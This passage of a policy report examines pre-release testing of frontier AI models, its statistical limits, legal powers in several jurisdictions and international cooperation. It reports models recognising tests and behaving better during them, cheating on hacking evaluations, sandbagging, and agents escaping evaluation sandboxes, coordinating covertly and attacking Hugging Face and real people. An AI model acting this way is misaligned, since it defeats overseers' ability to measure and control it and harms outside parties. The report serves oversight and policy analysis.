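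On transparency, AISI published a benchmark in June 2026 that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. The EU AI Act has a similar requirement, but companies must tell people even if they don't ask. The benchmark does not test explanations of decisions, such as why a loan was refused.

Fairness is missing from these checks. None of the titles and summaries on AISI's blog from February 2024 to October 2026 mentions testing for bias or discrimination. A basic test would be easy to add and would need no classified knowledge. Testers could give a model 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and ask whether each applicant should get an interview. Suppose the model gave the two applicants different answers in 1,000 pairs. If sex made no difference, there would be a 95% chance that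 the model favoured the man in between about 470 and 530 of them. A result of 600 to 400 would be strong evidence of bias.

Checking a model before deployment would not replace tests of finished products, which can have biases of their own. Singapore's AI safety institute has written about how to test AI systems, as opposed to models, in realistic environments with representative data.

### How a check can give the wrong answer

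A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass almost any check. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. Hiding a test is difficult. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent confined to an isolated environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of the agent's operator and some of the institute's research history, even though AISI had taken countermeasures.

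Models can also produce misleading scores by cheating, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may look more capable than it is, while one that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, looks less capable. Testers have to read the record of what the model did to find out which happened, and that record is very long when an agent works for 15 hours.

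Short access makes these checks harder. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, so only two such runs in a row would fit in that time. Testers can run many copies at once, but they need time to study the results and try again with better tools. With so little time, a failure may reflect the limits of the test more than those of the model. In April, for example, Claude Mythos Preview did not complete a range that simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI could not tell whether it was capable of attacking industrial equipment.

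For these reasons AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Test results can also overstate a model's practical value. The UK government, which has used frontier models to search its own code for flaws, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws.

A model can change after the check, too. Developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and users can train open-weight models further. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Attack methods also improve. In February, AISI published an automated method for getting past the strongest safeguards of the time. Even a thorough check before then could have missed the weakness, so testers would need to repeat their work after release.

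### What 300 clean trials prove

Even a perfect score leaves more risk than it appears to. Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. Let p be the true probability that it complies with such a request. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would still produce this clean result 5% of the time:

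(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A failure rate of about 1% is therefore still possible. That rate would mean about 100,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. When a large number of trials, n, produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
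| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But assuming that the requests are independent usually makes the model look safer than the tests justify. If the 300 requests are rewordings of 30 basic ones, the testers have learned less than the formula implies. Attackers also choose the requests most likely to work and try again when they fail. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get round its hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Monitoring can reduce this risk by blocking the account before the twentieth attempt.

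Pre-deployment checks are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, because proving that a model can do something takes much less evidence than proving that it can't. One genuine success on Zero Energy was enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise that network under those conditions. Twelve successes in 12 runs also show that it does so reliably, although they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

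### When release is too late

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. No decision about release could have prevented the attack, because it happened during the testing meant to inform that decision.

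Organisations other than OpenAI have also lost control of tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most of them used basic methods, such as exposed login details. In one case, OpenAI explains, the testing firm Irregular had intended to keep the models off the internet but misconfigured its environment.

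AISI reported an incident of its own in August. It had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work around 1 October: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs them. The limits make testing safer but less realistic. On Zero Energy, for example, the models could not look anything up online.

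Companies also use new models internally before release, often to write code, and may give them access to important systems. By the time an outside tester receives a nearly finished model, the company may have been using it for weeks. If the model can get around its controls, it may first endanger the developer's staff and the outside organisations its agents can reach.

In October 2026 AISI acknowledged that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing these risks. AISI wants to work with developers on better technical controls, which could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements. In September the prime minister had promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems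 securely and with appropriate transparency.

The same month, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It advises developers to give agents only the access their task requires, restrict communication between them, and assume that they will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Developers should also be able to shut agents down quickly, and should confirm that containment works before restarting them. The advice covers near misses, in which an agent almost escapes its limits, because these can expose a weakness before it harms anyone.

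Outside testers could apply the same logic by checking a model at several points: during training, before the company starts using it internally, and again before release. This would cost more and require access to unfinished models, which developers guard closely. The early results would also go out of date quickly, because further training can change the model's abilities.

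## Voluntary access or legal power to require a check

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI agreed to it. If OpenAI had refused, the institute would have had to wait for the public version and use it like any other customer. A government that wants to depend less on a company's goodwill can give a public body up to five legal powers:

1. Obtain information: the company must hand over its test results, risk assessments or incident reports.
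2. Test: the company must let officials, or experts they appoint, examine the model.
3. Set a standard: the government decides how much danger is acceptable, or which precautions are enough.
4. Delay or stop a release.
5. Punish: the government can fine a company that breaks the rules.

A government can have some of these powers without the others. California, for example, can fine a developer that fails to publish its risk assessments, but SB 53 gives the state no right to test the model.

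| | Information | Testing | Standard | Delay or stop | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Voluntary | Voluntary | Advice only | No power | No power |
| US (federal) | Voluntary, except that officials have demanded incident reports since October 2026 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Secret threshold for hacking ability | No licensing power, but officials have delayed releases | No penalties specific to frontier models |
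| EU | Compulsory | Compulsory if the AI Office asks | General duties in law, details in a voluntary code | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| China | Compulsory for public services | Compulsory before public launch | Detailed, mainly about content | Can block or suspend a service | Fines and suspension |

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

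The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission's AI Office can enforce these duties in several steps:

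1. It asks the provider for documents and other information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or, if necessary, to the source code.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. The provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
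4. It can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model, so an investigation does not depend on officials noticing the danger.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter assess four risks for each of their most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance what level of risk they would find unacceptable, and normally send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe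 or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Even in the EU, a developer does not need a public body's approval before releasing a model. The developer chooses the outside evaluator and the acceptable level of risk, and its report may reach the AI Office on the day customers get the model. The office's strongest powers are most useful after release, but they would do little about an open-weight model, because a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

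### China's test before launch

China comes closest to a compulsory government check. The security assessment in its 2023 rules takes place before launch and in practice applies to most chatbots. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets out the requirements. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers should be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

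The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The second is discrimination, including by sex, ethnicity and religion. China's check therefore covers a form of fairness that the British and American checks omit, although it applies to what a chatbot writes about women, not how a recruitment tool ranks them. The standard has little on hacking or weapons. The rules also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, so China's check would come too late to prevent an accident during development.

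China's example shows that a government can require a test before release without ending the development of strong models. But a government with the power to block dangerous chatbots can also use it to block chatbots whose answers it considers disloyal.

### The American framework and accord

The current American arrangements for testing come from President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified hacking test and a voluntary framework for government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while still developing a model. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners,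 whom the government helps to choose.

A draft in May had proposed a period longer than thirty days, but thirty is still more than the 18 that SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The greater limitation is that the test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

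The order expressly bars the use of this section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should have controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. The first layer includes keeping models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as several had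 done that summer.

This structure is sensible and resembles the one banks use to manage risk. Its weakness is that every layer answers to the company. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and gives the government no part in the tests, though its signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

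The administration's tone changed ten days later, on 9 October, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report. If the demand has legal force, it gives the federal government the first of the five powers, one that California already has.

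The administration has also restricted Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6, although its own order disclaims the power to do so. A company that sells to the government, needs its permission to export or fears displeasing it may treat a request as mandatory. Without a law, nobody has to publish the reasons for a delay, and the company has no obvious way to appeal.

### How Britain lost access to new models

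Britain's institute has always needed developers' consent to test their models. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name the developers that had refused.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim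 was to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Washington dropped the request 17 days after it became public. By then the institute had missed the chance to test these models before release. Kelly notes that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The company's cooperation may therefore have been weakening for other reasons too.

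A British law requiring a check would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse Washington's non-binding request. But it might also have forced them to choose between two governments, and the American one has far more influence over them. They could have complied with both by releasing the models in Britain later.

### The Commons committee and the government's answer

The dispute strengthened an argument already under way in Parliament. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Woollacott reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) that ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth".

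The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the most detailed case for new powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The MPs praise AISI but point out that it is not a regulator. They argue that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps they identify in Britain's arrangements correspond closely to the five powers.

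| Power | Gaps in Britain |
|---|---|
| Information | No safety evidence required before release; no compulsory incident reports; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Testing | No legal right of access to models; no independent verification of safety claims |
| Standard | No definition of acceptable harm; weak controls on training, containment and internal use; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo |
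| Delay or stop | No power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Punishment | Inadequate liability and redress |

The committee does not think a testing law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The ten gaps mostly concern dangerous models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) has separate sections on discrimination and the limits of human oversight, and also considers testing by regulators before a product reaches the market. Parliament has thus divided the subject much as governments have, with one report on frontier risk and another on human rights. A single law could cover both, but neither AISI nor Britain's equality commission could enforce all of it with its present staff.

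The AI minister, Narayan (2026), initially told Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The minister also recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833. The comparison supports building expertise, which AISI has done, but AISI has no equivalent of the factory inspectors' legal right to enter a mill.

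On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always remain in control of AI and proposed four guardrails for international agreement, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), for now the government is only asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation. It also announced another £500 million for measures that include testing frontier AI and defending public services from cyberattacks.

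The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more definite on 6 December and rejected compulsory outside testing before release. His main reason, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), was that Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid rules that make them harder to obtain. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) reports that Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. The government normally replies formally to a select committee within two months, so a full answer to the ten gaps is due in January 2027.

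### The argument for a compulsory check

The case for requiring a check has five premises:

1. Some releases could cause grave harm.
2. Developers' own tests are not enough to prevent it.
3. A public body can find what developers miss.
4. Voluntary access is too unreliable.
5. The gain in safety outweighs the delay and cost.

Each premise is open to challenge, and a person could accept the first three and still oppose a law.

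**Grave harm.** AISI told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage and the prime minister's statement that Britain's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Sceptics can answer that AISI called its forecast highly uncertain, and that the rise in reports could come from models already on sale or from victims getting better at recognising AI. No model's release has yet caused a catastrophe, and defenders also use the same hacking skills to find and repair weaknesses.

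These are good reasons to doubt any precise forecast, but the premise is only that grave harm is possible. AISI's tests have shown that two models on the market, without their safeguards, can take over a well-protected network that has no staff defending it. Even without knowing how likely a disaster is, a government may want to examine the next model before criminals do.

A developer testing its own model knows it better than any official and has more computing power for the tests. It also has strong reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin its reputation. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, which suggests that companies do act on bad news. But a developer would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. If a model helped criminals shut down hospitals, patients would suffer most of the harm, while the company would have earned all the revenue from releasing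 it early. Competition adds to the pressure, since a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. In July 2026 OpenAI also lost control of its agents during its own testing. This is evidence that good intentions are not enough, but it is not evidence that a public body would have prevented the incident.

The best argument for testing by a public body is that it can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and enemy tactics, which no company or private tester should have in full. This argument is much weaker for fairness, where the necessary knowledge is public. A private evaluator can be as good as a public one, as SecureBio showed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Governments have fewer specialists than the leading companies, and AISI has made mistakes, including the setup error on its hardest hacking test. But outside testers can be useful without being better than the company's staff. If the company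 misses 20% of serious faults and the outside team would miss half, together they will miss only 10%, provided that their misses are independent. Teams that rely on the same public benchmarks will gain much less.

The events of 2024 and September 2026 support the premise that voluntary access is unreliable more strongly than any other premise, at least for Britain. But a law could make companies less helpful. Engineers who want the testers' help may explain a model's odd behaviour and supply a version without safeguards, whereas a company under compulsion may send its lawyers and provide only the minimum that the law requires. Banking supervisors avoid some of this problem because they rarely use their legal powers, and banks cooperate partly to keep it that way. The AI Office follows the same logic in preferring to start with technical talks. A law could also specify what access includes,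 such as a version without safeguards and enough time to study it.

Suppose a check costs $5 million and delays a model by a month, which costs the developer and its customers $500 million. Suppose also that the disaster the check might prevent would cost $100 billion. The check is worth it if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than about 0.5 percentage points per release ($505 million divided by $100 billion). If the testers work while the company is preparing its launch, as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra, there may be no delay. Without a delay, the check would need to prevent only one such disaster in 20,000 releases.

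These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation shows that delay usually adds far more to the cost of a check than the testers' bill, so a government can make a check much cheaper by setting a firm deadline. The calculation cannot show that the check would work, and money spent on a test that never changes a decision is wasted.

### Medicines, aircraft and cars

Supporters of compulsory checks often point out that governments already require them for other dangerous products. Those industries have quite different systems.

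| Product | Before sale | Who does most of the testing | After sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, US | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each one | The company, in trials that the FDA oversees | The FDA can require warnings or withdraw approval |
| Aircraft, US | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design | The manufacturer, under the FAA's supervision | The FAA can ground every aircraft of that type |
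| Cars, EU | A national authority must approve the model | Technical services or the manufacturer, under official supervision | Authorities can order a recall |
| Cars, US | No approval; the manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards | The manufacturer, with official tests of some models | The road safety regulator can order a recall and seek fines |

Governments do little of the testing themselves, even for medicines. The FDA's main power is to refuse to let a company sell a drug until it has produced convincing evidence. AISI, by contrast, runs difficult tests itself but cannot demand evidence or act on the results. If a law required developers to submit evidence, the government would therefore need officials who can judge it, and perhaps fewer who can build a simulated network.

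American car regulation shows how a government can check a product without licensing it. Regulators set the crash standards, buy cars from dealers to test, and order a recall if one fails. Publishing test results can also put strong pressure on manufacturers. In 1997 the European testing programme Euro NCAP, which had no power to ban a car, gave the Rover 100 one star out of four for protecting adults, and Rover soon stopped making it.

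AI is harder to check than these products. Crash tests use agreed measurements, such as the force on a dummy's chest, but experts have not agreed on how much hacking ability is too much for an AI model. A car also has a known use, while a language model can write both poetry and malware. A medicine stays the same after approval, but developers update models every few months. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a review of that length would often finish after the model had become obsolete.

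The case for checking models before release is stronger for open-weight models than it is for cars, because a government cannot recall an open-weight model the way it can ground an aircraft or remove a drug from pharmacies. Some models also pose a danger during development that has no close parallel in the car industry, since a prototype car does not leave the test track by itself.

AI models can recognise a test and behave better during it, but they are not the only products that can. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to keep testing models in normal use after release, rather than checking them only once before deployment.

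### What opponents fear

Mandatory checks can do harm by slowing innovation, and medicine is the best-known example. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States tightened its drug law in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter law had roughly halved the flow of new medicines. Other researchers attribute much of the decline to different causes, partly because it also occurred in other countries. Testing delays useful drugs as well as useless ones, and patients who die waiting for a useful drug are less visible than those harmed by a bad one. Delaying the release of an AI model could similarly postpone a scientific discovery or the repair of a hospital's software. A short deadline, after which the company may release the model unless the tests have found a specific danger, would limit the delay.

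Large firms might benefit from a compulsory check because they can afford it more easily than small ones. A $5 million bill would be trivial to Google but could use up a start-up's annual budget. Legislators can exempt companies with lower revenue from most duties, as California does. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially as training becomes cheaper. A threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer than one based on revenue, though someone would have to test each model to know whether it qualified. The government could pay for that first test.

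The most serious objection to a power to stop releases is that a government could misuse it for political ends. An administration that could refuse a licence might use it to punish a company for criticism, or to demand a model that flatters the government. China's assessments already test for political content, and the White House removed a director of the US centre partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Supporters of a law can reply that American officials delayed models in 2026 without one. A statute could restrict the grounds for a delay, require written reasons and let a court overturn the decision. These safeguards would do little in a country whose courts are not independent, and a newly elected legislature could still widen the grounds.

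A compulsory check could also make people feel safer than they are. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In some areas, official approval also protects the manufacturer from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients generally could not sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. If AI legislation had the same effect, a developer that passed a four-day test might escape liability for a fault the test could not have found. A legislature can prevent this by stating that passing the check is not a defence in court, and the testers can help by publishing what they did not test.

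### Access without a licence

Most of these objections apply to the power to stop a release, and much less to the powers to obtain information and run tests. A public body that can examine a model before release but cannot block it has little opportunity to favour large firms or punish the government's critics. It would add no delay if it had to work within the company's schedule. The case for a legal right of access is therefore stronger than the case for a licence, particularly in Britain, where an able institute has lost access through no fault of its own.

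With only a right of access, an institute could not stop a company from releasing a model that testers had found could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It could only warn the public, perhaps vaguely to avoid helping attackers. A government could prepare for such cases, especially those involving open-weight models, by creating a narrow emergency power. For example, it could delay a release for 30 days after a specific finding and extend the delay only with a court's permission.

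Reynolds's objection would apply to Britain even under this lighter system, because a company that disliked the law could launch its models there late or not at all. Apple and Meta both held back AI products in the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continue to sell their models in the EU even though the AI Office can demand access to them. Britain is a much smaller market, so it would have less leverage on its own. It could reduce the risk by asking for roughly the same access as the EU does, which would require little extra work from developers.

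A law would also have to specify what the testers look for. The American test covers only hacking, and the four risks that every signatory of the EU's code must assess do not include discrimination. Companies would probably supply little beyond what the law named. A legislature that wanted the check to cover fairness could require a test with paired CVs, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a simulated network.

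## Cooperation between national institutions

A developer that sells a model in ten countries could face ten separate checks, each with its own questions and deadline. National institutions can avoid much of this duplication by cooperating, in any of four ways:

1. Sharing methods: an institution shows the others how it tests, and each then does its own work. This takes little trust, because nobody relies on anyone else's result.
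2. Testing together: several institutions run the same test on the same model and compare scores. They need access to the model, a common procedure and staff who can explain any differences.
3. Accepting each other's results: if Britain has tested a model for hacking ability, Japan does not repeat the test. Japan must then be confident that the British testers are competent and free to report bad news.
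4. Adopting one standard: every institution uses the same test and the same pass mark, so governments have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

Small differences in method can prevent institutions from using each other's results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institution that allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while one that allows five will report a success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). Medicines regulators have had similar trouble. The EU and the United States now accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but the American regulator recognised the last EU country's inspectors only in 2019, two decades after they first signed an agreement on the subject.

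Secrecy makes all four harder. Some test questions would help a terrorist, some details of a model belong to its developer, and some knowledge of threats comes from intelligence agencies. AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and ways of defeating safeguards. An institution could also keep its questions secret, run them on a partner's behalf and send back only the score, but the partner would then have to trust a result it could not examine.

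### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India have their own institutions but are not members. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they can share classified material with each other much more easily than with Kenya or the EU.

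At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutions had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The US centre hosted the meeting, and NIST announced two months later that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

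One advantage of the new emphasis is that governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test properly. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agree, and most of them are good laboratory practice. For example, evaluators should describe a test well enough for others to repeat it, and include estimates of uncertainty. Another point is closer to fairness. It says that evaluators should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. The members left open how to test whole AI systems, although fairness and human oversight depend heavily on the system around a model.

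The network completed its first shared guide in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. It advises testers to compare the software's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Testers should apply the same marking rules to every model, though the instructions may differ from model to model. The guide also warns that testers who automate may be tempted to measure whatever software can mark instead of what they want to know.

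The guide doesn't cover how to design a new test or interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, how a model tends to behave, and how much a model helps a human user. These exclusions cover most of what outside testers examined in GPT-6.2 Astra. Two institutions could both follow the guide and still judge the same model's safeguards by quite different methods. The members plan to work on agents next.

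### What the joint tests found

The network ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, ability in different languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Refusing harmful requests about privacy, violent and non-violent crime and intellectual property; resisting attempts to get round safeguards |
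| July 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models | Several | Agents: leaking sensitive information, fraud, hacking |

Britain, Singapore and the United States carried out the first joint test as a pilot. The second, led by Singapore, is the most informative about the shared principles. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and tended to be weaker outside English. A model that refuses to help a fraudster in English but helps in Telugu leaves Telugu speakers less protected, a form of unfairness that English-only tests would miss. The marks given by software sometimes differed from those of human reviewers, and literal translations did not always preserve a prompt's meaning across cultures.

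Singapore and Britain led the third exercise, which focused more on how to test agents than on their scores. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include all of the network's ten members except the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models.

These exercises were useful practice, but they did not test new frontier models. The first two used models that anyone could already download, so the testers did not need a developer's permission. No member agreed to accept another member's results in place of its own.

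### Three routes to an international standard

In 2024, when few of the institutions existed, Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compared three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI. Fort rated each group on responsiveness (how quickly it could agree on a standard and revise it), legitimacy (how widely others would accept the standard) and technical expertise.

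| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Examples of suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through the traditional standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Terminology, technical compatibility |

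The network closely resembles the first group, except that Germany and Italy are not separate members and Kenya has been added. Fort expected a small set of like-minded countries to move fast and considered them well placed to agree on safety thresholds. Two years later, they have a guide to one kind of test but no common threshold. One reason is that they are less like-minded than they were. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to temporarily withhold new models from Britain's testers.

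Other governments have since tried to go further without the United States. On 22 September the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and common standards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also suggested a new international body to verify compliance and to convene governments when AI passes agreed thresholds. Signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

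Britain, France and Japan did sign a different text in November, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also promised to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository, and they recognised the network's role in making results comparable. If they keep these promises, it will be much easier for one institution to judge whether it can rely on another's results. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The developers that signed agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

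The evidence on cooperation between the US and China is mixed. AI was a major topic of Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House in September 2026, and the two countries began a dialogue on it, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Two months earlier, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described their positions as moving apart. Fort's suggestion that they start with incident response still looks sensible. Neither government wants an escaped AI agent on its networks, and they could exchange warnings without revealing how capable their best models are. The American agencies' published advice on containing agents would give negotiators a starting point.

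The third group already has a working process, but it is slow. Standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, so one published in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, might not get its first revision until late 2026. Fort also suggests that this group cover shared methods for interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), although NIST's plan lists interpretability among the topics that need more research first.

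The three routes can be combined. The network could draft a testing method and then submit it to the international standards bodies, which would give the method wider legitimacy. The July 2026 guide completed the first of these steps. It builds on a draft by NIST, so the United States has considerable influence over the network's methods even when it stays out of the joint tests.

### From a principle to a testable requirement

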